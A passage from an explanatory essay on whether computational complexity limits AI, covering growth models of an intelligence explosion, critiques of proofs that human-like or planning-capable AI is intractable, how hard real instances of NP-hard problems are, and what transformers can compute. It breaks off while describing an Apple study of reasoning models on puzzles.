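Gwern objects that the AI could copy itself, which would give it a successor 100 percent as intelligent with almost no effort. Naam's numbers are also inconsistent. The team has just built an AI of intelligence 2, which should have taken four units of effort. If the team supplied those units over four periods, the AI would supply eight in the same time, enough to build a mind of intelligence 2.83, which is 41 percent more intelligent than the AI.

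Naam's second post uses a spreadsheet made by a reader, Paul Baumbart, and assumes that an entity of intelligence 1 can create one of intelligence 2. Intelligence levelled off in almost every version where the difficulty of creating a mind rose faster than that mind's intelligence. One reading of the quadratic version gives each mind four units of effort per unit of intelligence. Successive levels of intelligence are then 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, approaching 4 without reaching it.

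On this reading, the ceiling appears because every generation has the same amount of time and starts from nothing. If each mind instead builds on earlier work, its effort adds to the total and the ceiling disappears, even though the effort required rises as steeply as before. The levels after 2 are then about 3.46, 5.09 and 6.80, and later generations each add nearly two units.

A simple equation describes the general case. Let a system supply effort at a rate equal to its intelligence I, and let the total effort needed to reach I, counted from the beginning, be I to the power k. In a short time dt the system supplies I·dt units of effort. Raising its intelligence by a small amount dI costs k·I^(k−1)·dI. Setting the two equal gives the growth rate:

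dI/dt = I^(2−k) / k

If k is 1, the growth rate equals I, so intelligence grows exponentially. If k is 2, the rate is a constant one half, so growth is linear. If k is above 2, the rate falls as intelligence rises. The table starts each system at intelligence 1. One unit of time is the time the starting system would need to repeat all the work that went into making it.

| Total effort to reach I | Growth over time | Time to reach 2 | Time to reach 10 | Time to reach 100 |
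|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | exponential | 0.7 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| I squared | linear | 2 | 18 | 198 |
| I cubed | as the square root of time | 4.5 | about 150 | about 15,000 |
| 2 to the power I − 1 | roughly logarithmic | 0.7 | about 62 | about 6 × 10^27 |

If the work required grows exponentially with intelligence, each further unit of intelligence eventually takes almost twice as long as the one before. Progress would in practice come to a standstill, although the equation contains no maximum. At low levels, exponential growth can require less work than cubic growth, so the system in the last row reaches 10 before the cubic one does.

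Diminishing returns can limit a system's intelligence, but only if they diminish fast enough. Walsh gives the example of a system in which each improvement is half the size of the last, so its intelligence never more than doubles. This holds if the system starts at 1 and first gains 1/2, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1. But gains of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also keep shrinking, and their total eventually passes any number.

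The equation also assumes the system's hardware stays the same. If computing power instead grows exponentially, and the system's effort equals its intelligence multiplied by computing power, then intelligence grows exponentially when the required effort rises quadratically with intelligence. It grows roughly linearly when the required effort rises exponentially. Naam's second post includes hardware that the AI designs for itself but leaves out other hardware improvements.

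In this model, intelligence means speed at AI research, so a system of intelligence 2 supplies twice the research effort of a system of intelligence 1 but doesn't necessarily plan twice as far ahead. If research speed grows exponentially but the computation needed for an n-step plan grows as 2^n, the planning horizon may increase by only a fixed number of steps per year. A system could therefore improve explosively at research but slowly at a hard planning task, unless its research found a better way to plan.

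Complexity theory doesn't determine the value of k. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats this as the central question: how much more cognitive ability does a system gain by using its abilities to improve itself? He looked for evidence in human evolution. The human brain is three to four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, and he saw no sign that the returns to improving brains had fallen steeply as they evolved. Natural selection doesn't get better at improving brains as brains improve, so this is evidence about how hard it is to improve them without that feedback. It is weak evidence about software, though, because evolution changed brains by very different means.

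Gwern finds clearer signs of diminishing returns in comparisons between species. A cat has about 760 million neurons, eleven times as many as a house mouse's 71 million, but cats aren't as good at catching mice as that ratio might suggest. Humans have 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as cats. Although each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, humans still transformed the planet.

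The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that sustained acceleration is unlikely, partly because good ideas become harder to find. He cites a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Keeping up that pace came to require 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But the number of transistors grew roughly a millionfold over those decades, so the effort per doubling rose only as about the fifth root of the number of transistors. If research effort had grown in proportion to that number, the doublings would have come faster and faster. The difficulty for an intelligence explosion is that effort might not grow that fast, because experiments and factories also take time.

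In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) examines the mathematics of this feedback more generally and finds the same patterns for similar growth rates. Ability grows linearly if the rate of improvement is constant, as the square root of time if the rate is inversely proportional to ability, and logarithmically if the rate falls exponentially as ability rises. At the other extreme, if k is below 1, the equation above makes intelligence infinite after a finite time. Ord shows that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous. In practice, each round of improvement takes time. If rounds have a minimum length, only finitely many fit into any finite period, and if each improves the system by a finite amount, its ability stays finite.

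In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a case in which rounds of improvement keep getting shorter. Suppose AI systems do all the work of doubling computer speed, and each doubling also doubles their own speed. If the first round takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and infinitely many rounds fit into four years. Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds can shrink indefinitely. Improving the software around a model may take seconds, but improving its training takes months, and developing a new way to manufacture chips can take decades.

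Ord considers it plausible that progress will speed up as AI takes over research, settle into a faster exponential once the rounds of improvement stop getting shorter, and finally level off. He warns against assuming that only the limits of intelligence itself could stop it. Even an optimal reasoner would need experiments, could lose games in which the opponent starts with an advantage, and might face intractable prediction problems. Progress could stop well before reasoning becomes optimal, at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, or earlier still because of flaws in the system that began the process.

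Computational hardness is therefore one of several possible limits, and another may come first. Gwern replies to Naam that growth doesn't have to continue forever to matter, because it will end above the human level wherever it ends. Ord's list shows that this isn't guaranteed, since improvement could stall at almost any point. But even a slow explosion could be disruptive. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, every year would bring a decade of progress.

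### Learning to behave like a human

Both arguments so far assume that someone can build a human-level AI. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a human could exist. But they claim that finding one by machine learning is intractable, and that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy".

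The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under far better conditions than any real engineer. She can collect as many examples as she has time for, each pairing a situation with something a human might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Her task is to find a program, no longer than a set limit, that picks suitable behaviours in new situations.

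Dr Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better than chance. If one in 1,000 possible behaviours suits each situation, choosing at random succeeds 0.1 percent of the time, and the program must beat that by a margin that shrinks no faster than polynomially as the descriptions of situations get longer. Her method of producing the program may fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success meets a similar condition. According to the Ingenia theorem, no polynomial-time method can do this. The result relies on NP-hardness, so it assumes that NP-complete problems have no efficient randomised algorithm, as theorists expect.

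The proof starts from a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be hard in 2022. A source produces strings of n zeros and ones, each labeled 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than random guessing. The problem is to determine which is true, and it is intractable even though the two cases are very different.

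Suppose Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method that always worked. Anyone could give it labelled strings as if the strings were situations and the labels were human behaviours, then test the resulting program on new strings. A program that beat chance would show that a perfect predictor exists, and repeated failures to beat chance would show that one almost certainly doesn't. The method would therefore solve Hirahara's problem efficiently, so no such method can exist.

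Van Rooij and colleagues infer that the resources needed to produce human-like AI become astronomical as situations approach real-world complexity. They conclude that existing systems, which took a feasible amount of time to build, must fail in a vast number of situations, however convincing they seem. They argue that substantial parts of cognition, such as language and reasoning, are also intractable to produce. They add that engineers could not get around this by building the parts separately, because combining them efficiently would amount to solving the original intractable problem.

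Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds a gap between the theorem and this conclusion. The proof requires a learning method that works on any examples an efficient process can generate, including Hirahara's artificial strings, but Dr Ingenia only needs one that works on human behaviour. Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players, for example, almost always make legal moves. A method could exploit that structure and still fail completely on the strings. The theorem therefore shows only that no method can learn every pattern an efficient program could produce, which researchers have known in broad terms since the 1980s.

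Guerzhoy shows that the same reasoning would rule out tasks that computers can already learn. Substituting the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for human behaviour changes no step of the proof, yet neural networks learned to classify those photographs years ago. The reasoning would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. The mistake is like calling one particular set of logical clauses hard to satisfy because the general problem is NP-complete.

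The theorem's defenders could try to show that human behaviour contains patterns as hard to learn as Hirahara's. People can follow complicated procedures with pen and paper, including procedures for encrypting messages, and no learner could predict the encrypted text without the key. But Guerzhoy doubts that this failure would be interesting. Learning may also become much easier if the examples include the procedure's intermediate steps or its code. A successful proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to account for the assumptions built into particular learning methods, such as those that make some types of neural network especially suited to images. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that learning human-like behaviour is tractable.

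Van Rooij and colleagues argue that if Dr Ingenia's task is intractable even under ideal conditions, the real one must be at least as hard. This doesn't follow, because they made her task easier in some ways, such as giving her perfect data, but harder in another, by requiring a method that works on every source of examples. Their standard for success, beating chance, is also so low that the conclusion is difficult to believe. Almost every string of letters as long as an email is gibberish, so a language model that writes one acceptable reply in a hundred is already far better than chance. They could answer that the theorem concerns what happens as situations become more complex, but then it doesn't establish the level of complexity at which existing methods must fail.

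Even a proof without this gap would establish a limit only on imitating humans. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became better than any human at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It was trained to find winning moves, whether or not a person would have played them.

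## Whether real problems are as hard as the worst cases

The argument for a cap on superintelligence assumes that the tasks worth doing are as hard as the general problems in the theorems. *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* supports this with everyday examples. Finding a meeting time for a dozen busy people is a scheduling problem, packing a suitcase under a weight limit is the knapsack problem, and planning a round of errands is the travelling salesperson problem. All three are NP-hard in their general form. In the essay's errands example, ten errands allow over three million routes and 15 allow over a trillion.

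A computer can find the shortest route without trying them all. It works out the shortest way to visit each small set of stops and uses the results to handle larger sets. With n stops this takes roughly n² × 2^n steps, or about seven million for 15 errands, which takes a fraction of a second. The suitcase is even easier. Thirty items allow over a billion selections, but if the limit is 20 kilograms and weights are measured to the nearest 10 grams, there are only 2,000 possible total weights. A program can consider one item at a time and keep the most useful selection for each total, which takes about 60,000 steps. The number of steps for the errands still grows exponentially, though, so 50 errands would take almost 90 years at a billion steps per second.

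Hardness theorems concern methods that must solve every instance of a problem. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that a solver may still handle a particular instance by exploiting some regularity in it, accepting an approximate answer or finding a way to avoid the problem. How much this helps varies greatly between problems.

### Nearly optimal answers

Better methods solved problems with more than 50 stops long ago. In 1954 George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson found the shortest tour of 49 US cities, with a proof short enough to check by hand. The University of Waterloo lists later records of 318 cities in 1980, 7,397 in 1994 and 85,900 in 2006.

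The method behind these records starts with an easier version of the problem, which allows a tour to use a fraction of the link between two cities, such as half. A computer can solve this version quickly, and the length of its solution is a lower bound, meaning no real tour can be shorter. The method then adds rules that every real tour obeys and the fractional solution breaks, which raises the bound. If the bound is still below the length of the best tour anyone has found, the method splits the problem into cases and repeats these steps for each.

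*Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) reports that the record computation took over 136 years of processor time. Before the split into cases, the extra rules had already brought the lower bound to within 0.0007 percent of the best tour's length. A heuristic program by Keld Helsgaun had already found a tour of exactly the optimal length, so the computation was needed only to prove that no shorter tour exists.

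Much larger problems are manageable without a proof that the tour is the shortest possible. One test problem has 1,904,711 stops, which include every registered city and town in the world and some Antarctic research bases. Helsgaun's tour of them is at most 0.0471 percent longer than the shortest possible, according to University of Waterloo's *World TSP*. By contrast, a provably optimal tour of 100,000 points, placed so that the tour draws the Mona Lisa, would be a new record, according to University of Waterloo's *TSP Test Data*.

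The number of cities is also a poor guide to difficulty. University of Waterloo's *XIA16928* lists a 16,928-city problem as open, although it has only a fifth as many cities as the record. The best known tour for the open problem is 52,850 long, and the lower bound is 52,838.

These results undermine the premise that hard problems stay out of reach at large sizes. A superintelligence would also have very little to gain on this task, since existing methods have found a world tour that it could shorten by at most 0.0471 percent.

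Approximation works this well partly because the cities lie on a map. If distances can be arbitrary, no fast method can guarantee even a poor approximation unless P equals NP. Suppose that roads join some pairs of n towns, and that the distance between two towns is 1 if a road joins them and 1,000n if not. A tour that uses only roads has length n, while any other tour is more than 1,000 times as long. A method that always came within a factor of 1,000 of the shortest tour would therefore determine whether a road-only tour exists, which is an NP-complete problem.

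Satisfying logical clauses has a sharper limit. A clause with three different variables fails only if all three have the wrong value, so random guessing satisfies seven-eighths of such clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that if P differs from NP, no polynomial-time method is guaranteed to beat that fraction by any fixed margin, even when some assignment satisfies every clause.

*Many Common Problems are NP-Hard* argues that raising the standard for a "good enough" answer can make the work grow exponentially. Håstad's result suggests that this is right for some problems, and that this increase can come well before the standard is a perfect answer. But the result limits only what an algorithm can guarantee, and a heuristic without a guarantee may satisfy every clause in most of the formulas people give it.

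### Any plan that works

A planner can also accept any plan that reaches the goal instead of looking for the shortest one. In the blocks world, unstacking everything and rebuilding takes at most two moves per block. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992) shows that writing such a plan takes time proportional to the size of the problem. A slightly better method moves a block straight to its final place whenever it can. Its plans are at most twice as long as the shortest, and its running time grows at most as the cube of the problem's size.

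Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard because of what Gupta and Nau call deadlocks. Suppose block A is somewhere above C in one stack and D is somewhere above E in another, and the goal is to put A above E and D above C. Neither A nor D can go straight to its final place until the other has moved, so one of them must go to the table first. A single move to the table may break several deadlocks at once, and the hard part is choosing the fewest moves that break them all.

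Planning researchers had long used the Sussman anomaly, in which achieving one goal gets in the way of another, to illustrate why the blocks world was difficult. The anomaly contains no deadlocks, and Gupta and Nau's simple method solves it in the minimum three moves.

In other problems too, finding a plan is easier than finding the best one. Bylander cites a proof that finding the shortest solution to a sliding-tile puzzle on an n-by-n board is NP-hard, but people can find a solution by completing one row after another. Rintanen observes in *Engineering Efficient Planners with SAT* that finding a plan is often very easy if the planner may use enough time steps, but proving that no shorter plan exists is often very difficult. On many of the longer problems from planning competitions, his planner found a plan but did not determine whether plans existed at 30 to 50 shorter lengths.

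Accepting a worse plan doesn't make every problem easier. If the table has limited room and the blocks differ in size, even the shortest plan can be exponentially long. Bylander's theorem about general planning concerns whether any plan exists, so accepting a worse one doesn't help with the instances used to prove it. A plan that takes twice as long as necessary may also be useless to someone who has to finish before a competitor.

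### Structure in the instance

Bylander's hard instances encode the workings of a computer. Most problems that planners meet are much more regular, and general-purpose software can exploit the regularity without anyone specifying it.

One approach turns a planning problem into a logical formula. The planner chooses a number of time steps, makes a copy of every variable and action for each step, and writes clauses that only a valid plan can satisfy. It then passes the formula to a SAT solver, a program that looks for an assignment satisfying all the clauses. The solver picks a value for one variable, works out which other values this forces, and repeats. If it reaches a contradiction, it adds a clause ruling out the combination responsible, so that it won't try that combination again, and backs up. Engineers use such solvers to verify designs, route circuits on chips and schedule work.

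Rintanen's *Planning as Satisfiability* adds a simple rule for choosing the solver's next variable. The solver takes a goal that its plan doesn't yet achieve, picks an action that could achieve it as early as possible, and treats that action's preconditions as new goals. On one satellite problem with 5,185 state variables and 989,250 possible actions, the formula had 19.89 million variables. The solver found a plan in 14.5 seconds without backtracking, not counting the time needed to write the formula. This formula was far larger than the typical one, which had fewer than two million variables.

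Yet random problems with just 40 state variables can be very hard. Rintanen generated 4,500 of them with between 70 and 310 actions each. With fewer than about 80 actions, most problems obviously had no solution. With more than about 160, there were so many plans that almost any sensible search found one. The hardest problems lay in between, where plans were rare but not obviously absent. The planners failed to solve some of these within five minutes.

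Many other hard problems have a similar band. Random 3-SAT formulas, for example, are hardest when they have a little over four clauses per variable. Theorists use "average-case difficulty" to mean the typical amount of computation needed to solve instances drawn from a stated distribution. That amount depends heavily on whether the distribution favors the easy or hard regions.

Rintanen's planner solved 1,416 of 1,646 competition problems within half an hour each. He attributes its success largely to the simple structure of the standard tests. Other researchers had rewritten NP-complete problems, such as finding cliques in networks, as planning problems. His planner solved only 439 of 1,920 such problems within five minutes each, though some had no solution and the planner could not confirm that.

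It is uncertain whether a superintelligence would face easy problems or hard ones. Competition problems about transport and pipelines resemble everyday work more than random formulas do. But when people can solve a problem easily, they may add demands until it becomes hard. An airline that can easily schedule its aircraft has a reason to add flights until the timetable barely fits and few workable schedules remain.

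### Searching fewer options

When a planner does have to search, it can try to examine fewer options at each step. The effective branching factor is the number of options it still has to examine at each step. The table shows how many steps ahead a planner can look by examining a trillion sequences, and how many more steps a thousandfold increase in computing adds.

| Effective branching factor | Steps ahead | Steps added by a thousandfold increase |
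|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 3 |
| 2 | about 40 | about 10 |
| 1.1 | about 290 | about 72 |

A factor of 1.1 roughly means that the planner has only one option to consider at most steps and two options about once every seven steps. The computing required still grows exponentially with the number of steps. Going from 290 steps to 580 would take a trillion times as much, and doubling again to 1,160 would take a trillion trillion times more. But being able to look 290 steps ahead instead of 12 is still a large advantage.

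Some pruning doesn't change the answer. Once a chess program finds a reply that refutes a move, it can ignore the other replies. If it examines the best moves first, this pruning reduces the effective branching factor to about the square root of the original, from roughly 35 to six, and doubles the depth it can reach.

Learned heuristics can remove far more options, but they sometimes remove the right one. Suppose a heuristic keeps a good option 99 percent of the time at each step, and one mistake ruins the plan. The chance of making no mistake is then about 67 percent for a 40-step plan and about 5 percent for a 290-step plan. The risk is smaller if many plans would work, or if the planner can notice a mistake and recover.

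A planner with a perfect estimate of the distance to the goal would not need to search, because it could always choose the action that brought it closer. Such an estimate is hard to obtain. Nissim, Hoffmann and Helmert (2011) study a method that merges states only if they behave identically, then measures distances in the merged state space. The estimates are perfect, but the merged state space is exponentially large even in trivial domains, so they look for ways to shrink it by treating some groups of actions as the same.

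Training a heuristic also takes computing power. AlphaZero played millions of games against itself in training, which took far more computation than choosing one move. But once trained, the program can use what it learned in any number of games. A general-purpose algorithm of the kind in the theorems starts from nothing on every instance, so it can't reuse earlier computation this way. The benefit of training lasts only while new problems resemble those the program was trained on.

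### Dividing a plan into pieces

People planning a journey from Oslo to Kyoto usually choose the flights first and then work out how to reach the airport, rather than comparing complete sequences of footsteps. Dividing a problem this way can save far more computation than pruning.

A 30-step plan with ten options at each step has 10^30 possible sequences. If the planner already knows milestones that split the plan into ten independent pieces of three steps each, each piece has 1,000 possible sequences, and the planner has to examine only 10,000 in total. Doubling the length to 60 steps then doubles the work, as long as the pieces stay the same size. *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* shows that planning at a coarse level first and then filling in the details can reduce an exponential search space to a linear one, but adds that the assumptions behind this result would be difficult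 to guarantee in general.

This assumes that the planner has good milestones and that the pieces don't interfere with each other. The more widely the effects of each choice spread, the more combinations the planner may have to check. Suppose that each of the ten pieces has five possible solutions. If the pieces all draw on the same fuel and money, a choice in one may rule out choices in any other, and the planner may have to check all 5^10 combinations, or almost ten million. If each piece affects only the next one, the planner can compare the solutions in neighbouring pieces, with 25 pairs at each of nine joins, or 225 in total.

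Solving one piece of a problem can also force a planner to undo earlier work. Korf (1985) gives the example of the 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube, which can be solved by putting one small cube after another in place. Every method known at the time had to disturb some small cubes that were already correct. Korf therefore searched in advance for macro-operators, fixed sequences of moves that put one more small cube in place and restore the others by the end. A solver with a complete table of these sequences can look up its next moves instead of searching.

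Knoblock (1994) tried to find divisions that avoid some of this interference. His program ALPINE analyses a problem and builds coarse versions of it, chosen so that filling in the details preserves the structure of the coarse plan. In his experiments, this significantly reduced the search. But even a perfect division can't shorten a plan that has to be long. In the Tower of Hanoi, where a player moves a stack of discs one at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one, n discs need 2^n − 1 moves.

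In a discussion below *10 quick takes about AGI*, its author offers engineering as weak evidence that useful problems can usually be solved with intelligence. Engineers build engines and processors by designing standard components and combining them. Trying random designs until one worked would involve a combinatorial explosion, and somebody who had never seen a modern processor might guess that designing one was intractable. The evidence is weak partly because it comes from problems that people have solved, which may be the ones that divide easily into parts.

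### Problems that stay hard

Cryptography depends on problems that are hard in nearly every case. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, and a computer testing a trillion per second would need about 10^19 years to try them all. Nobody has published a much faster general attack on the best 128-bit ciphers. Because software chooses the keys at random, they have no regularities that a heuristic could learn.

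For some problems, mathematicians can prove that typical instances are about as hard as the worst. One is the discrete logarithm, which protects many internet connections. Given a prime p and numbers g and h, the task is to find the power x for which g^x leaves remainder h when divided by p. To solve a difficult h, one can multiply it by g^r for a random r. This produces a random instance whose answer is x + r, and subtracting r gives the original answer. A method that solved one in a hundred random instances for a given p and g would therefore solve any instance with the same p and g after about a hundred attempts on average.

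Knowing that a problem is NP-hard tells us little about whether its typical instances are difficult. Ordinary computers often do well on NP-complete scheduling problems but cannot factor the large numbers used in encryption. Yet factoring is not known to be NP-hard, and most theorists doubt that it is. The same is true of finding discrete logarithms. Peter Shor discovered in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could solve both problems efficiently.

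Even in cryptography, attackers look for regularities that the designers left behind. *Complexity no Bar to AI* describes how the US National Security Agency could spend heavily on breaking a few numbers that many systems share, bringing the cost per victim far below the usual estimates. *10 quick takes about AGI* expects that even a superintelligence will be unable to break some ciphers, but doubts that this would protect anyone from a system that could attack its targets by other means.

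An opponent can also turn rare worst cases into common ones. Quicksort, a sorting method, usually takes about n log n steps but can take n squared on some lists. As *Complexity no Bar to AI* notes, an attacker can overload a server by sending it such lists. One defence is to choose at random how to divide the list, so that the attacker can't predict which lists will be slow. Human opponents are harder to deal with because they can watch a planner and look for situations that its heuristics handle badly.

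Chaotic systems, such as the weather, limit planners in a different way. Small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially, so each extra day of useful forecast requires measurements that are more accurate by some constant factor. A better algorithm can't replace missing measurements. One commenter on *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that people's reactions to a plan are chaotic in this sense, which would extend the problem well beyond the weather, but offers no measurements to support this.

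### Protein shapes

In a post discussed in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Naam gave protein folding as an example of an exponentially difficult problem. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. If each link in a chain of 100 could take three positions, there would be about 5 × 10^47 possible shapes. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-hard even in a simplified model where the chain lies on a grid and has only two types of link.

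DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 nevertheless predicted the shapes of most proteins in a 2020 blind test, many with accuracy close to that of laboratory measurements. It doesn't search through all possible shapes. Its developers trained it on the roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. It also compares a protein with related ones from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, for instance, they probably touch in the folded protein.

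Evolution had also removed many of the hard cases. Most natural proteins have to fold quickly and reliably to be useful, so a chain that was hard to fold would probably get stuck in the wrong shape, and natural selection would tend to eliminate it. Berger and Leighton's theorem covers every chain in their model, including those that no living thing could use.

AlphaFold 2's success therefore doesn't contradict the theorem or provide a fast method for arbitrary chains. It is less accurate on proteins with few known relatives, and it predicts the final shape but not how the protein folds into it. It also needed many measured examples, which many other hard problems lack. Still, anyone who had used the theorem to forecast what AI could do for biology would have been badly wrong.

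### Mathematical proof

Finding proofs is another formally hard search in which computers have made progress. Trying every string of symbols is infeasible, but a language model trained on existing mathematics can lower the effective branching factor by suggesting a small number of promising steps. A proof checker such as Lean rejects any that are invalid, and the system can then try again, which limits the effect of the model's mistakes.

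OpenAI's and Anthropic's competing 2026 proofs that VP differs from VNP, a question open since 1979, are prominent examples. Lean's checks make a faulty logical step very unlikely, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. If the proofs hold up, AI will have succeeded at a search on which mathematicians had been stuck.

AI proofs of some open questions would not show that proof search is easy in general. Mathematicians tend to work on questions they expect to have a proof that people can understand, and companies have more reason to announce successes than failures. To estimate how often AI can settle an open question, we would need to know how many others the same systems tried and failed to settle. The general method that Gödel asked von Neumann about would also have to find short proofs unlike anything in the mathematics a model has learned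 from.

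## How long a plan language models can carry out

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it runs all the text so far through a neural network called a transformer. How long a plan the model can handle therefore depends on how much the network can work out in a single pass, and on how much the model gains by writing down intermediate results and reading them back.

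### What one pass can compute

A transformer is a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the layer before it. Each layer processes all tokens at the same time, so longer text requires more computation but doesn't lengthen the longest chain of dependent steps. The number of layers determines the length of that chain. Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers.

Some tasks seem to need a longer chain. Suppose five cups hide five different balls, and someone repeatedly swaps two of the cups. To work out where the balls end up, a model has to combine all the swaps in order, and no fixed number of layers appears to be enough for arbitrarily many swaps.

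In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) studied how far writing out steps lifts this restriction. Earlier work had shown that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0, the class solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size whose gates can take majority votes. If standard conjectures hold, TC0 excludes both the cup problem and the problem of deciding whether a map of one-way streets has a route from one point to another. Finding out whether a route exists is planning in its simplest form, with every state listed and every outcome certain.

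A model can do more computation if it writes intermediate steps, because each new token comes from another pass. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with t written steps can simulate t steps of a Turing machine. Each token records what the machine writes on its tape and how it moves. The network finds the symbol in the current cell by attending to the last token that recorded a change there. If the number of steps grows only logarithmically with input length, the model gains little. One step per input token is enough for the cup problem. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

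In this respect, transformers are like ordinary computers. If P differs from PSPACE, no digital machine, including a transformer, can solve the general planning problem in polynomially many steps.

The proof concerns idealised transformers, whose numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the text. It shows that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. Written steps also help models with fixed precision. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Li and colleagues showed that these steps let a model with few layers solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need many layers. But Merrill and Sabharwal warn that running a large transformer polynomially many times is probably impractical. An algorithm that takes n squared steps would need a million tokens at n = 1,000.

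### Claimed limits on planning

Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue in *Hallucination Stations* that language models must fail at any task above a certain complexity. They estimate that a model performs about N²·d operations on a prompt of N tokens, where d is the number of values that represent each token. They conclude that the model will "unavoidably hallucinate" if the prompt describes a task that needs more operations than that, such as one that takes n³ steps. They apply the same reasoning to AI agents, including agents that check other agents' work.

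The N²·d estimate is too low even for one pass. Sikka and Sikka report that Llama-3.2-3B performs about 109 billion operations on any 17-token prompt, but with its d of 3,072, N²·d is less than a million. The more serious problem is that a model can do more computation with every token it writes. It could multiply two matrices by writing out one small multiplication after another, and Merrill and Sabharwal's result extends this to any polynomial-time algorithm.

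Sikka and Sikka doubt that written reasoning helps, partly because a single step may be too complex for the model to compute in one pass. But a Turing machine breaks every computation into trivial steps, so this can't be an obstacle in general. They are right that models have too few tokens for many complex tasks. Multiplying two 100-by-100 matrices by the school method takes a million multiplications, far more than most models can write out in one answer. But a larger token budget raises this limit, and a model that can run a program doesn't have to write out the steps at all.

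Their argument about checking has a similar gap. They write that to confirm that a tour of 20 cities is the shortest, an agent would have to compare it with roughly 10^17 others, but this assumes that the agent uses no bounds or shortcuts. The method that builds up tours from small sets of stops needs only about 420 million steps.

In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no deterministic AI system of any kind can be accurate, trusted and human-level at planning, under strict definitions of these terms. A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, although it may reply "don't know". It is trusted if people assume that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving each instance for which a human has a provably correct solution. In their version of planning, a program computes the state that each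 move leads to, and the system must either find moves that reach the goal or establish that none do.

The proof constructs a planning problem from a program that calls the system to determine whether that same program will run forever. The program stops if the system returns "yes" and loops forever if it returns any other answer. Each stage of the program's run is a state in the planning problem, and stopping is the goal.

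An accurate system can't answer that the goal is unreachable, because the program would then stop and reach it. It can't answer that the goal is reachable either, because the program would then loop forever. So it has to reply "don't know", and the program never stops. Anyone who trusts the system to be accurate can follow this argument and conclude that no plan exists, but the system can't give that answer.

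In a related result, Panigrahy and Sharan construct, for any size T, a search problem that the system can't answer in fewer than about T steps, although a person who trusts the system can prove the answer in a few lines.

Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that these are worst cases and that the system might still solve a vast number of interesting problems. A different system could solve this problem by the same reasoning as the people, though it would have its own unanswerable problem. People face similar traps, since nobody can correctly answer "no" to the question "Will you answer no?" The theorem also covers only systems that never make a mistake, so it doesn't apply to any current language model. Some difficulty remains even when errors are allowed. For systems that give probabilities accurate to within 25 percentage points, Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result about predicting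 whether programs stop. But neither result sets a maximum length for ordinary plans.

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, does derive one. Suppose that a transformer has L layers and represents each token by d values, and that the planning problem has s states and a actions. According to Guo, the longest plan that the transformer can produce with a success rate of at least two-thirds grows no faster than

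L² log d / (log s + log a)

The numerator measures how much information the network can carry from step to step, and the denominator measures how much information is needed to name one state and one action. Doubling the number of layers could therefore make the longest plan four times as long, while doubling d would hardly change it. The derivation assumes that the model writes only a small number of steps, so the limit doesn't apply to a model that writes at length.

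Guo also reports that observed plans are much shorter than the formula predicts. For a blocks world with four blocks, which has 73 states and 12 actions, the formula predicts 89 steps for a transformer with 32 layers and a d of 4,096. The longest plans observed had between 1.4 and 1.8 steps, about a fiftieth of the prediction. Accounting for five causes, including a mismatch with the training data, lowers the prediction to about 31 steps, which leaves a factor of about 17 unexplained. Guo therefore describes the bound as "a qualitative rather than quantitative predictor".

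### Following a known rule

A plan can be easy to find but take many steps to carry out. The Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves with ten discs and 1,048,575 with twenty, but a simple rule gives every move without any search. The player moves the smallest disc on every odd-numbered move, always cycling through the pegs in the same direction, and makes the only legal move with another disc on every even-numbered move. The puzzle therefore mainly tests how long a solver can follow a rule without making a mistake.

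In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. They used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles: swapping two rows of checkers, ferrying pairs of people across a river, and rearranging blocks. They analysed 25 attempts by each model at each puzzle size, generally with a limit of 64,000 tokens, and checked every move with simulators.

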